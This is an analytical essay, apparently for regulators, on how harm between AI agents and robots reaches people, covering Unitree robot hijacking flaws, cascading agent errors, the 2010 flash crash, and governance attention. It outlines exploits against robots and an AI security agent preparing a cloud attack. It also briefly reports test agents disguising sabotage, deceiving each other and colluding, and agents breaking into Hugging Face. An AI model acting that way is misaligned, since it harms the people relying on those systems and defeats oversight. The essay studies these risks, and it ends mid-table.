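In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models made by the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains how an attacker could exploit it. An owner connects a new robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. These messages are encrypted, but the keys were built into the robots and Makris had already published them. Anyone who encrypted the word "unitree" with those keys could pass as an authorised user. The attacker could then send a command in place of the Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run it with full control of its system.

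An infected robot could use its own Bluetooth to find and infect other Unitree robots nearby, so the researchers called the flaw "wormable". However, the attack they published only made a robot reboot. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) says only that the attack could spread this way.

In a later demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, a hijacked robot used a short-range wireless signal to infect a second robot that wasn't connected to any network, according to OODA Loop's *single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Keeping a robot off the internet is therefore not enough to protect it. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that owners should also turn off Bluetooth.

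In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two other flaws, this time in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid for research and teaching. One of his attacks relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave any logged-in user the secret key to any robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested the attack's spread on two robots in one room. Unitree had fixed the cloud service in July, which stopped the attack from working in that exact way. Modern Robotics & A.I. adds that new firmware (the software built into the robot) came out on 1 September and reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hadn't checked this.

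Researchers have now shown that one robot can infect another, which they hadn't shown as of September 2025, but they haven't shown an outbreak. For an infection to keep growing, each infected robot must on average infect more than one other before its owner notices. A single robot in a police station probably wouldn't infect any others. A laboratory or warehouse with thirty robots within Bluetooth range would be much more exposed, but one owner would bear most of the damage to the robots.

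If one hacked robot infected another, the people nearby would be in more danger than the second robot's owner. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a demonstration in which a security researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at a reporter, swinging its fist. If such a robot can pass on the attack, infection between robots mainly matters because it could hurt more people, so even a regulator who cares only about people has a reason to stop it.

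Robots that never touch each other can share a vulnerability if they use the same cloud service. A researcher found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command others in the same region. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he tested this on two vacuums he owned and gained access to the second one's camera, home map and Wi-Fi password. About 674,000 vacuums in the region sent a reply linked to the command feature and may have been exposed, but nobody has shown that an attacker took over any of them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw in July 2026 without owners having to do anything.

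A robot could also attack the systems that other agents depend on. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) put an AI agent for security work on a Unitree G1 and showed that it could move from gathering information to preparing an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service, but they did not carry out the attack. If successful, it might have cut off or misdirected robots far outside Bluetooth range, along with any software that relied on the same service. The attack would not have used the robot's arms or legs, so for this kind of harm a humanoid is like any other computer brought into a building.

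## Estimating how much harm reaches people as agents multiply

An attack on a robot maker's cloud service harms people only when something they rely on stops working, and the same is true of most damage between agents. To estimate how much of this damage harms people, a regulator first has to know how it reaches them.

### From a damaged agent to a person

Harm between agents reaches people most directly as lost money or service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a company where one agent handles new staff, another sets up their computer accounts and a third arranges their pay. If another agent wrecks the pay agent's records the day before payday, a new employee won't get her wages on time. The company can pay her a few days late, which mostly ends the harm.

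A damaged agent that keeps working can do more harm than one that stops. Suppose the first agent receives a false start date for the new employee and the other two copy it. A fourth agent checks the records and approves them because all three agree. The employee then has to persuade someone that three matching records are wrong. Reid and colleagues call the spread of an error from agent to agent a cascading reliability failure, and they call agents' tendency to reinforce each other's errors conformity bias.

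In July 2025, Reid and colleagues thought that most of the risk to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough, and much less from agents that deceive. This judgement may be out of date, since agents in Anthropic's tests were disguising their sabotage a year later. But simple errors, such as a wrong date, are probably still more common than hidden attacks.

Agents can also use up resources they share with people, as Anthropic's test agents did when they swamped a job queue. If patients' software assistants checked a clinic's booking site for cancelled appointments many times a second, the site might stop responding to everyone. A patient without an assistant would then lose out because of a conflict between other people's software. SIPRI imagines a worse case in which one state's attacking agent and another's defending agent each learn that aggression works. Their cyberattacks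 escalate across networks that people who have never heard of either agent depend on.

Finally, many copies of one model can fail in the same way. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that if a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws will be everywhere, and that tests of a single model can't predict the effects of using it so widely. The danger is easy to miss because the average number of failures can stay the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent to order blood, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have a problem on a typical day, and their neighbours can lend them blood. If the agents always fail together, then on about one day in 100 every hospital has a problem and none has blood to lend.

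Real agents would fall somewhere in between. Anthropic's test agents often made identical choices. The company expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but still to behave much more alike than people would.

A flaw shared by many agents can hurt people even if no agent damages another. It also helps a hostile agent, because an input that breaks one agent with the flaw will probably break the others too.

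### The flash crash of 2010

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of trouble among automated traders that reached ordinary people. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., with prices already volatile and buyers becoming scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company set a program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

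That rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. But the high-frequency trading programs that bought some of the contracts soon began to pass them back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. A program that measures only trading volume can't distinguish this from real demand, so it doesn't slow down.

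By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover.

By then, the fall had spread to shares. Some traders had been buying the cheap futures while selling matching shares or funds, which pushed share prices down. Other firms cut back or stopped trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

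Many of these trades came from ordinary investors. Some had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls below a certain level. An investor with $10,000 of shares might have set such an order to limit her loss to $1,000. If her shares sold at 55% below their earlier price, she received $4,500. Within half an hour, most prices were back near their old level. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level, so her sale would not have been cancelled.

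The trillion dollars SIPRI gives as the cost of the crash is better read as a temporary fall in the market's value, since people who didn't trade that afternoon had recovered nearly all of it by 3:08. Those who sold near the bottom took lasting losses, and those who bought from them gained. The investor who lost $5,500 was harmed, but the total harm must have been far below a trillion dollars.

### The dispute over causes

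CFTC and SEC staff treated the mutual fund's order as the trigger. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined what high-frequency traders did next, using records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They compared changes in traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. This relationship stayed the same during the crash for high-frequency traders but changed for slower intermediaries.

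The fast programs traded during the crash much as they did on ordinary days. This isn't reassuring, because a regulator who had tested them on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing unusual. They were also never going to absorb the order, since the fast and slow intermediaries together never held a net position of more than about 6,000 contracts and the fund wanted to sell 75,000.

All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts are not independent.

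The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, rejected the official explanation. It pointed out that the fund's order made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but the figures are a fair objection to blaming a single seller. The order could still have started a fall that other programs carried further.

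Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never sold at the going price. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the going price. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara put more weight on a dangerous imbalance of orders in the hours before the crash, though later studies disputed how unusual it was.

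In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Other traders' programs reacted to the orders as if they were real, which let him buy at lower prices. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash, but his guilty plea doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused.

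Sarao's trick is very close to what the buying agent did to the parts shop, so to the extent that it caused the crash, the crash includes wrongful harm between agents. To the extent that the mutual fund's lawful order caused it, a group of programs failed without any of them wronging another. A regulator has to choose between these explanations or combine them to assign blame, but can largely leave the question open when studying how people got hurt, because under any of the explanations the small investors lost money when their automatic orders reached a market with almost no buyers.

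### Pairs and contacts

A simple counting argument suggests that harm between agents will eventually overtake harm to people. Suppose there are H people and A agents. Each agent could deal with each person, which makes HA possible human-agent pairs. Each agent could also deal with A − 1 other agents, and counting each pair once gives A(A − 1)/2 pairs of agents. Agent pairs are more numerous when

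A(A − 1)/2 > HA, which simplifies to A − 1 > 2H.

In a company with 50 employees, possible agent pairs first outnumber possible human-agent pairs when the company adds its 102nd agent, by 5,151 to 5,100. For the whole world, with roughly eight billion people, this happens at about sixteen billion agents. The gap then widens quickly, because doubling the number of agents doubles the human-agent pairs but roughly quadruples the agent pairs.

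The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, but most of those pairs will never interact. A shopping agent, for example, will deal with a few sellers, a bank and a delivery firm. If each of A agents deals with k others, there are kA/2 connections, so doubling the number of agents only doubles the connections if k stays the same. Ten million agents make about 50 trillion possible pairs, but only 100 million connections if each agent deals with 20 others.

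If each agent also serves a fixed number of people, the ratio of agent contacts to human contacts stays the same as agents multiply. It changes only if each agent deals with more partners or deals with the same ones more often. Both could easily happen. For example, an agent can readily ask a hundred suppliers for a quote, which a person would find tedious.

The pair count is more accurate for shared resources, because every agent that joins a crowded queue slows all the agents already in it, even if they never exchange messages. But one more agent in a queue of a million delays each of the others very slightly, so the number of affected pairs is a poor measure of the size of the harm.

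Anthropic makes a related prediction that doesn't depend on pairs. It thinks agents could plausibly interact with each other more than people interact with each other or with agents, before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well. Thinking in terms of volume is probably right, but a large volume only matters if enough interactions go wrong and enough of the damage reaches somebody.

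### A worked estimate

The expected harm to people is the number of contacts between agents, times the chance that a contact causes damage, times the average damage when it does, times the share of that damage that reaches people. The figures in the following example are invented, only to show how these factors combine.

Suppose people have a million contacts with agents in a year, and one in 100,000 goes wrong and costs the person an average of $100. That makes ten harms and $1,000 in damage. Agents also have ten million contacts with each other, with the same rate of harm and average damage, which makes 100 harms and $10,000 in damage. Most of that damage never reaches people, because a blocked agent tries again a minute later or finds another seller. If 5% gets through, people lose $500 from contacts between agents.

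So ten times as many contacts produce half as much harm to people. The two totals become equal at 20 million agent contacts. How much harm a doubling of agents adds depends on how contacts grow. If they grow in proportion to the number of agents, one doubling brings them to 20 million. If they grew like pairs, one doubling would bring them to 40 million, at a cost of $2,000, twice that of the human contacts.

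The 5% matters just as much:

| Share of damage that reaches people | Cost to people of 10 million agent contacts | Agent contacts that would cost people $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 100 million |
| 5% | $500 | 20 million |
| 10% | $1,000 | 10 million |
| 50% | $5,000 | 2 million |
| 100% | $10,000 | 1 million |

A regulator with a small budget could reasonably ignore these contacts for now if the figure is 1%, but at 50% they would do people five times as much harm as the contacts with humans.

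With robots, the share can exceed 100% if the $100 covers only the damaged machine. Ocado's small grid fire, for example, led to thousands of cancelled orders. If each $100 of damage to a robot cost people a further $300, their losses would total at least $30,000 over ten million contacts. A retry often solves a clash between programs, so it would be a mistake to apply a share estimated from those clashes to machines that carry food, blood or passengers.

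An average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that, on top of the small harms, one agent contact in a billion causes a failure that costs people $10 million. Ten million contacts have about a 1% chance of including such a failure, so the expected cost of these failures is $100,000, two hundred times the original $500. A regulator who watched for a year would most likely see only the $500. Estimates based on recorded incidents will therefore tend to be too low unless they allow for future events like the flash crash.

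"Contact" also needs a definition. If two agents exchange 300 messages to agree on one sale, the sale could count as one contact or as 300. Either works if the rate of harm uses the same unit, but multiplying a rate of harm per sale by the number of messages would overstate the harm by a factor of 300.

### When harm spreads

The estimate so far assumes that each harm stops with the agent it hits. If a damaged agent goes on to damage others, the total is larger. Let R be the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. One damaged agent then leads to R more, who lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

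1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 5 at R = 0.8, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95, so a small rise in R has a large effect when R is near 1. In the invented example, R = 0.8 would turn the $500 into $2,500, and 4 million agent contacts, instead of 20 million, would match the cost of human contacts.

When R is above 1, the sum has no limit and the harm can spread through the population. At R = 1.5, the expected number of agents harmed is about 58 in the tenth round alone and more than 3,000 in the twentieth. The harm may still die out early if the first few damaged agents happen not to pass anything on. Otherwise it continues until few vulnerable agents remain or somebody intervenes.

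The formula treats every affected agent as typical, but some agents usually have more connections than others. An agent that supplies prices to a thousand others can pass an error to all of them, while one that books appointments may pass it to none. Two systems with the same average R can therefore behave very differently, and damage to a well-connected agent deserves more concern than it would if judged by the average.

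R also depends on how alike the agents are. A false report that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the next, so a chain of identical agents is likely to have a higher R than a mixed one. But identical agents can also fail at once because they all received the same bad input from outside. The failure hasn't spread between agents in that case, so 1/(1 − R) doesn't apply, and the number of failures is the number of copies that received the input.

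The formula also counts damaged agents rather than harmed people. If a false delivery date passes through five scheduling agents and a clerk corrects it before any van leaves, the total is 5, but nobody loses more than a few minutes. If the third agent controls a drug cart, a patient may miss a dose before the clerk corrects the date.

### How many agents there are

Robots are the easiest agents to count. The number of industrial robots in operation rose 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 by 2029, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. At 9% a year, the number in operation would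 double in about eight years.

Service robots are growing faster from a much smaller base. IFR reports that manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Transport and logistics robots are the most likely to meet another company's robot in a corridor or on a pavement. But one year's shipments don't show how many robots are in use, since that also depends on how long older ones last.

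The 5 million figure is a poor guide to how many robots could harm each other. The federation counts any reprogrammable arm that can move along three or more axes, including arms that repeat one fixed movement all day. Many of these arms hardly choose their actions, so they aren't artificial agents in the relevant sense. Yeni Şafak reports that 59% of new robots handle materials or tend machines and another 16% weld or solder. Five million robots make about 12.5 trillion possible pairs, but nearly all of these are machines in different buildings that will never meet.

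Public figures for software agents are much weaker. Moltbook's 2.6 million registrations are one of the few large numbers available, but they cover only one site. We can't tell from them how many of those agents were active a month later, and they exclude agents that work inside companies. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. A firm may run a hundred copies of an agent for ten minutes and then delete them, so the number created in a year would be far higher than the number running at any one time.

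Traffic between agents is harder still to count. Anthropic says it has "a lot of uncertainty" about what these interactions look like at scale, and it gives no count to support its prediction about their volume. The companies that host the models could probably produce partial figures from their logs. But if a buying agent runs on one company's model and a selling agent on another's, each company sees only its own side of the deal and may be unable to tell that the other party was an agent.

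The closest thing to a measurement of the rate of harm in real use comes from Wikipedia, which had at most about one conflict per 2,500 bot edits. That ceiling is forty times the invented rate of one in 100,000, but the losses were tiny. Frequent trivial losses can matter much less than rare serious ones, so measuring the rate alone isn't enough.

Nobody can yet calculate a rate of harm for agents built on language models in ordinary use. The calculation requires a count of harms and a count of contacts, and apart from the maths agents there are hardly any cases to count. For the same reason, nobody has measured the average loss, the share that reaches people, or R. Reid and colleagues leave out the severity of failures because, they argue, it depends too much on where a firm uses its agents.

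The robot count is already precise enough, but the share of damage that reaches people could be anywhere from 1% to well over 100%. That range changes the estimate more than a hundredfold, so the share would be worth measuring first. A marketplace could pick 400 clashes between agents at random and ask the owners what each one cost them. If 20 had cost somebody money, about 5% of clashes would be reaching people, give or take two percentage points. The share of damage reaching people would remain less certain, since one of those 20 clashes might account for most of the money lost.

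## Measuring where research and governance attention goes

Whether anyone pays for a survey like that depends partly on how much attention harm between agents gets now. Attention takes many forms, from laws to research money, and these have no common unit, so people usually count whatever is easiest to collect:

- Documents. A researcher can count how many laws, bills and guidelines mention a problem. This is cheap, but a sentence in a bill that never passed counts as much as a law with inspectors behind it.
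- Papers. These show what researchers work on, except for whatever companies keep to themselves.
- Tests. System cards show which problems developers check for before they release a model.
- Money and staff. This would probably be the best measure, but budgets seldom list spending by type of AI risk.

A low count of papers or laws shows that a problem is neglected only if there is also evidence that the problem is serious and that nothing else deals with it. Few laws specifically address falling pianos, for example, because pianos rarely fall and ordinary negligence law covers the ones that do.

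### What governance documents cover

The most useful count of documents comes from researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who sorted more than 1,000 documents by the risks they address. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced the work in April. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a copy of the archive from 23 March 2026.

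The researchers used a list of 24 risks. One is multi-agent risks, a category that includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures. Harm between agents is only part of this category, so a document that dealt only with price-fixing algorithms would count as covering multi-agent risks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored each document on its coverage of each risk. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it mentions it briefly, without specific measures, and 3, or "good coverage", means it sets out clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

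Some invented texts about the parts shop illustrate the scoring. A bill calling for an agency to study how AI agents might disrupt one another would get a 2. A rule would get a 3 if it explained how marketplaces must limit unpaid reservations to keep AI agents from using them to block rivals. An AI rule that set the same limit without mentioning this danger would probably get a 1, because a document has to address the risk itself. An ordinary fraud statute wouldn't get a score, since AGORA typically leaves out general laws that happen to apply to AI.

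The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that more documents covered AI system security than any other risk. AI welfare came last and multi-agent risks second to last. In an earlier pilot with about 950 documents, CSET listed governance failure ahead of security, but the same two subjects were at the bottom.

Exact counts for part of the archive appear in a study by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They looked at 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are some of their results:

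| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
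| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The 684 documents contain 2,628 mentions of the 24 risks, if each risk is counted once per document. Only about one in 290 of these mentions concerns multi-agent risks, while security gets 37 times as many. But only 22% of the documents that mention security give it good coverage, and the share is below 50% for every risk.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention when they fit a category that regulators already have, as privacy does. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and it is often unclear who should be held responsible for them. This explanation is plausible, but the study only counts documents, so it can't show why officials wrote them as they did.

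### How far to trust a count of nine

With so few documents, a low error rate can change the count substantially. If the model missed multi-agent risks in 1% of the other 675 documents, the true count would be about 16.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. If nine documents in 684 mention multi-agent risks, six documents picked at random would have about an 8% chance of including one, so the comparison probably showed very little about how well the model recognises this risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still working on a systematic validation and is relying on spot checks until then.

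The known bias would inflate the count, because the model tends to report coverage that isn't there when a document contains a lot of language about governance. Someone should therefore read the nine documents before quoting the number in a budget request.

None of this is likely to change the place of multi-agent risks near the bottom, though the count of nine is much less certain. The model would have to have missed 175 documents for multi-agent risks to get as many mentions as privacy.

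The count can't support claims about the whole world, because most of the archive comes from the United States, most of that from the federal government, and nearly all of it is in English. It could miss a great deal of activity in Beijing or Brussels. It includes proposals as well as enacted laws, and it gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. The federal count stops in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic published its conflict test, so it excludes any official response to either.

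### What experts worry about

Whether nine documents are too few depends partly on how serious people who study AI risks think this one is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

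For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Every expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, followed by power centralisation, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. Multi-agent risks were outside the top five on both measures and ranked 23rd on coverage.

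Ranks are a crude guide here because the experts barely distinguished between the leading risks. The five risks rated most severe are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. The most popular concern was chosen by 26.8% of the experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if each expert had picked three risks at random. The ratings are public, so readers comparing ranks can also check the gaps between scores.

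A comparison with the security of AI systems is more useful. Security didn't make either top five. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance and five risks more than 10%. Security and multi-agent risks weren't among those five, so both fell between 5% and 10%, yet federal documents mention security 37 times as often as multi-agent risks. This is fairly good evidence that official attention doesn't follow expert concern.

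The expert ratings from Saeri and colleagues are weaker evidence that the concern is justified. Many people would find a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, despite precautions, very high for any of these risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts aren't trained forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Some experts volunteered, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do so. The experts who rated multi-agent risks had all claimed expertise in them, and some presumably hope for funding.

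The survey also used the broad definition. An expert worried about errors spreading from one bank's agents to another's would rate multi-agent risks as severe even if they didn't care whether agents harm each other. Several of the same researchers produced the survey, the map and the federal count, so a poorly defined category would distort all three.

Losses like the parts shop's fit the survey's scale, which includes financial loss and property damage. The owner's £600 loss would count as negligible, since that level goes up to $10,000. If the same trick cost 100,000 shops £600 each, the £60 million total would count as substantial, the middle level. An expert's concern about harm between agents therefore depends heavily on whether they picture one incident or many.

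The scale has no category for harm that matters for an agent's own sake. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights to cover it, and many found this difficult. The main charts omit AI welfare, and the authors warn against taking its low ratings to mean that the experts consider it unimportant. The ratings therefore don't allow a fair comparison between the experts' level of concern about AI welfare and the zero federal documents on it.

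Hung and colleagues tried to put concern and coverage on a single scale for each sector of the economy. They took the experts' rating r of how vulnerable a sector is to a risk, from 1 to 5, and the share s of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

divergence = (r − 1)/4 − s

For example, the experts rated finance 5 for fraud, which is rescaled to 1, and finance appears in 20% of the documents on fraud, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest average divergence across all the risks, using an average that gives extra weight to large divergences. This matters because automated traders already deal with each other constantly.

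But the formula makes most sectors look neglected, because a document on fraud doesn't have to mention finance. Hung and colleagues offer it only for ranking sectors. Even the ranking is unreliable for multi-agent risks, because a single one of the nine documents can move s by 11 percentage points. Many general financial rules are also missing from the archive.

### Attention from researchers

A shortage of specialists doesn't seem to explain the nine documents. In the Delphi study, 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, slightly more than the 103 who claimed expertise in AI system security. Claiming expertise is easy, and the study didn't sample researchers at random, but a regulator could probably find specialists to advise it on these risks.

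Researchers also seem to think the subject is worth funding. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to compare research areas in AI reliability and security. It scored each area out of 25 by multiplying its importance by its tractability, meaning how likely funding is to produce progress. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked high. Forecasting what AI will be able to do came first, and six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities.

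A funder should probably give the 2025 survey more weight than the Delphi study, which didn't assess whether anyone could do much about each risk. Experts in the survey named eight other areas they thought very important but too difficult to tackle with $10 million over two years. A modest grant for multi-agent research looks more likely to be useful than one for any of those areas.

AI companies published little on the subject until recently. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They named multi-agent safety as one of three areas with few or no papers, and didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to work on it.

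That expectation now looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic, whose experiments of August 2026 are this kind of research. Customers who run agents in groups want them to work together, so the company has a commercial reason to find out why they fail to, but less reason to study how its agents treat a competitor's. The multi-agent tests in its 2026 system cards mostly measure how much agents get done together.

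No count yet shows whether companies' policies match experts' concerns. The MIT researchers plan to examine public documents from AI developers and other large companies next, according to MIT Sloan.

### Attention under other names

A search for "multi-agent risks" will miss work that uses other words, partly because the category is so new. MIT's risk repository listed 23 risks when it launched in August 2024, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports that the repository had gained a category for multi-agent risks by December 2025. Most of the years in the federal count came before the category was added. The model scored documents for the idea and not just the phrase, but officials who had no name for a problem were probably less likely to write about it separately.

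The idea that one agent might attack another dates back to at least 1999, when Jansen and Karygiannis wrote *Mobile Agent Security* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mobile agents were programs that could move from one computer to another to do a job, such as finding a cheap flight. The paper sorts threats by who attacks whom, and one category is attacks by one agent on another. An agent might pose as someone else, flood another agent with messages, read or change its data without permission, or deny having made a deal.

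The buying agent's false orders combined the first two of these tricks. A designer who had read the 1999 report might have made the parts shop's selling agent check who was ordering. So harm between agents isn't a new discovery, and ordinary security work provides some of the protection against it.

How much current work already helps depends on the kind of harm. The table takes some cases from earlier sections and gives the category on MIT's list, apart from multi-agent risks, that seems to fit each one best:

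| Case | Closest other category | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a rival's stock records | Security of AI systems | 332 |
| An agent places false orders | Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 |
| Two delivery robots wreck each other in a doorway | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 |
| Agents swamp a shared job queue | None that fits well | – |
| Selling agents agree on a minimum price | None that fits well | – |

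Few of these documents are likely to treat another agent as the attacker or the damaged party. That doesn't always matter, because a rule requiring a good password protects the stock records from a rival's agent as well as from a human thief. But the buying agent never needed a password, since anyone could place an order, and the agents in the job queue had permission to use the queue. Security work mostly concerns outsiders who get in, and does much less about agents that misuse legitimate access.

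Work on agents themselves can be hard to find too. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares its categories with those in various laws, standards and risk lists, and finds strong coverage of AI agents only in frameworks written specifically for them. An official who checked only the general frameworks would conclude that hardly anyone had considered the subject.

Attribution could also progress substantially without adding to the nine documents. Companies already manage "machine identities", the accounts and keys that programs use, and this could help establish whose agent placed an order. But *Who Governs the Machine?* points out that MIT's repository doesn't treat governing these identities as a main area of risk, and that surveys of attacks on agents don't connect those attacks to how companies manage identities.

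Labels probably explain a good part of the apparent neglect of intrusion and deception, but much less of the neglect of crowding and collusion. We can't confirm this from the MIT count, because nobody has checked how many of the 332 security documents contain measures that would work against another agent.

### Which harms should come first

Some people would leave the balance roughly as it is. Direct harm to people is more serious than most damage to software, and there is far more evidence of it. Fraud and privacy breaches already hurt people every day, while nobody has yet documented a case in which one firm's language-model agent damaged another's and cost the firm money. The experts in the Delphi study were also most concerned about harm to people. A regulator would need a good reason to take inspectors off fraud to study disputes between shopping agents.

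Others think this approach will miss harms that arise only when agents interact. On security, Schroeder de Witt argues that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a network of them from secret collusion or from attacks that spread. In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Campedelli argues that his field should study how machines interact and stop treating AI only as a tool. He also asks whether theories of crime developed for humans will explain what agents do to each other.

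The best evidence for this side is probably Anthropic's test in which information was split among the agents in a group. With most of the models, the groups usually chose wrongly, while a single agent with all the facts rarely did. The 2010 flash crash also supports this side.

Defenders of the current balance can argue that most of these harms matter only when they reach people, and that rules about outcomes already apply then. If a bank loses its customers' money, a regulator can act whether the cause was one faulty agent or a conflict among forty. Measures for single agents, such as limits on which files each one can change, also help limit harms between agents.

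This reply is strong for losses that are visible and easy to repair, but weaker when nobody can tell what went wrong. A regulator who sees only that customers lost money may order the bank to fix one agent, even though each agent worked as intended and the fault was in how they reacted to each other.

The other side's best reply is that we would expect a lack of cases even if harm between agents were common. Incident databases have no field for a damaged agent, firms rarely report such losses, and few tests put different companies' agents together. The Delphi ratings also date from before the incidents and experiments of summer 2026, so the same experts might give higher ratings now.

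"Nobody has looked" could justify spending money on almost anything, but it is more convincing here than usual because controlled tests have already shown agents sabotaging and deceiving each other. Those tests justify looking for real cases, though they don't show that there are many.

The two sides disagree less about budgets than they seem to. Direct harm can deserve far more money in total even if the next pound would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a public testing body has twenty staff who all test single agents for harm to people. The twentieth probably finds fewer new problems than the first did, whereas the first person to test agents from different companies together would have very little earlier work to repeat. That difference could justify moving one person even if direct harm is ten times as important, but it wouldn't justify moving ten.

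Timing also favours a small early effort. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. At that pace, a bill on harm between agents introduced in Congress on the day their count ended would become law in November 2027. Legislators who wait for a serious case could be two years late. If they start now, however, they may write rules for problems that better models or simple limits on permissions will have solved before the rules become law. Tests and surveys carry less of that risk, because a testing body can drop a useless test much faster than a legislature can repeal a law.

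## Checking what existing law already covers

The false orders at the parts shop are a useful test of existing law because they cost somebody money without a break-in, a broken machine or, perhaps, any human instruction. Suppose the shop's owner knows whose agent sent them. Under English and American law, the owner's options are roughly these:

| Area of law | Who can act against whom | What they must prove |
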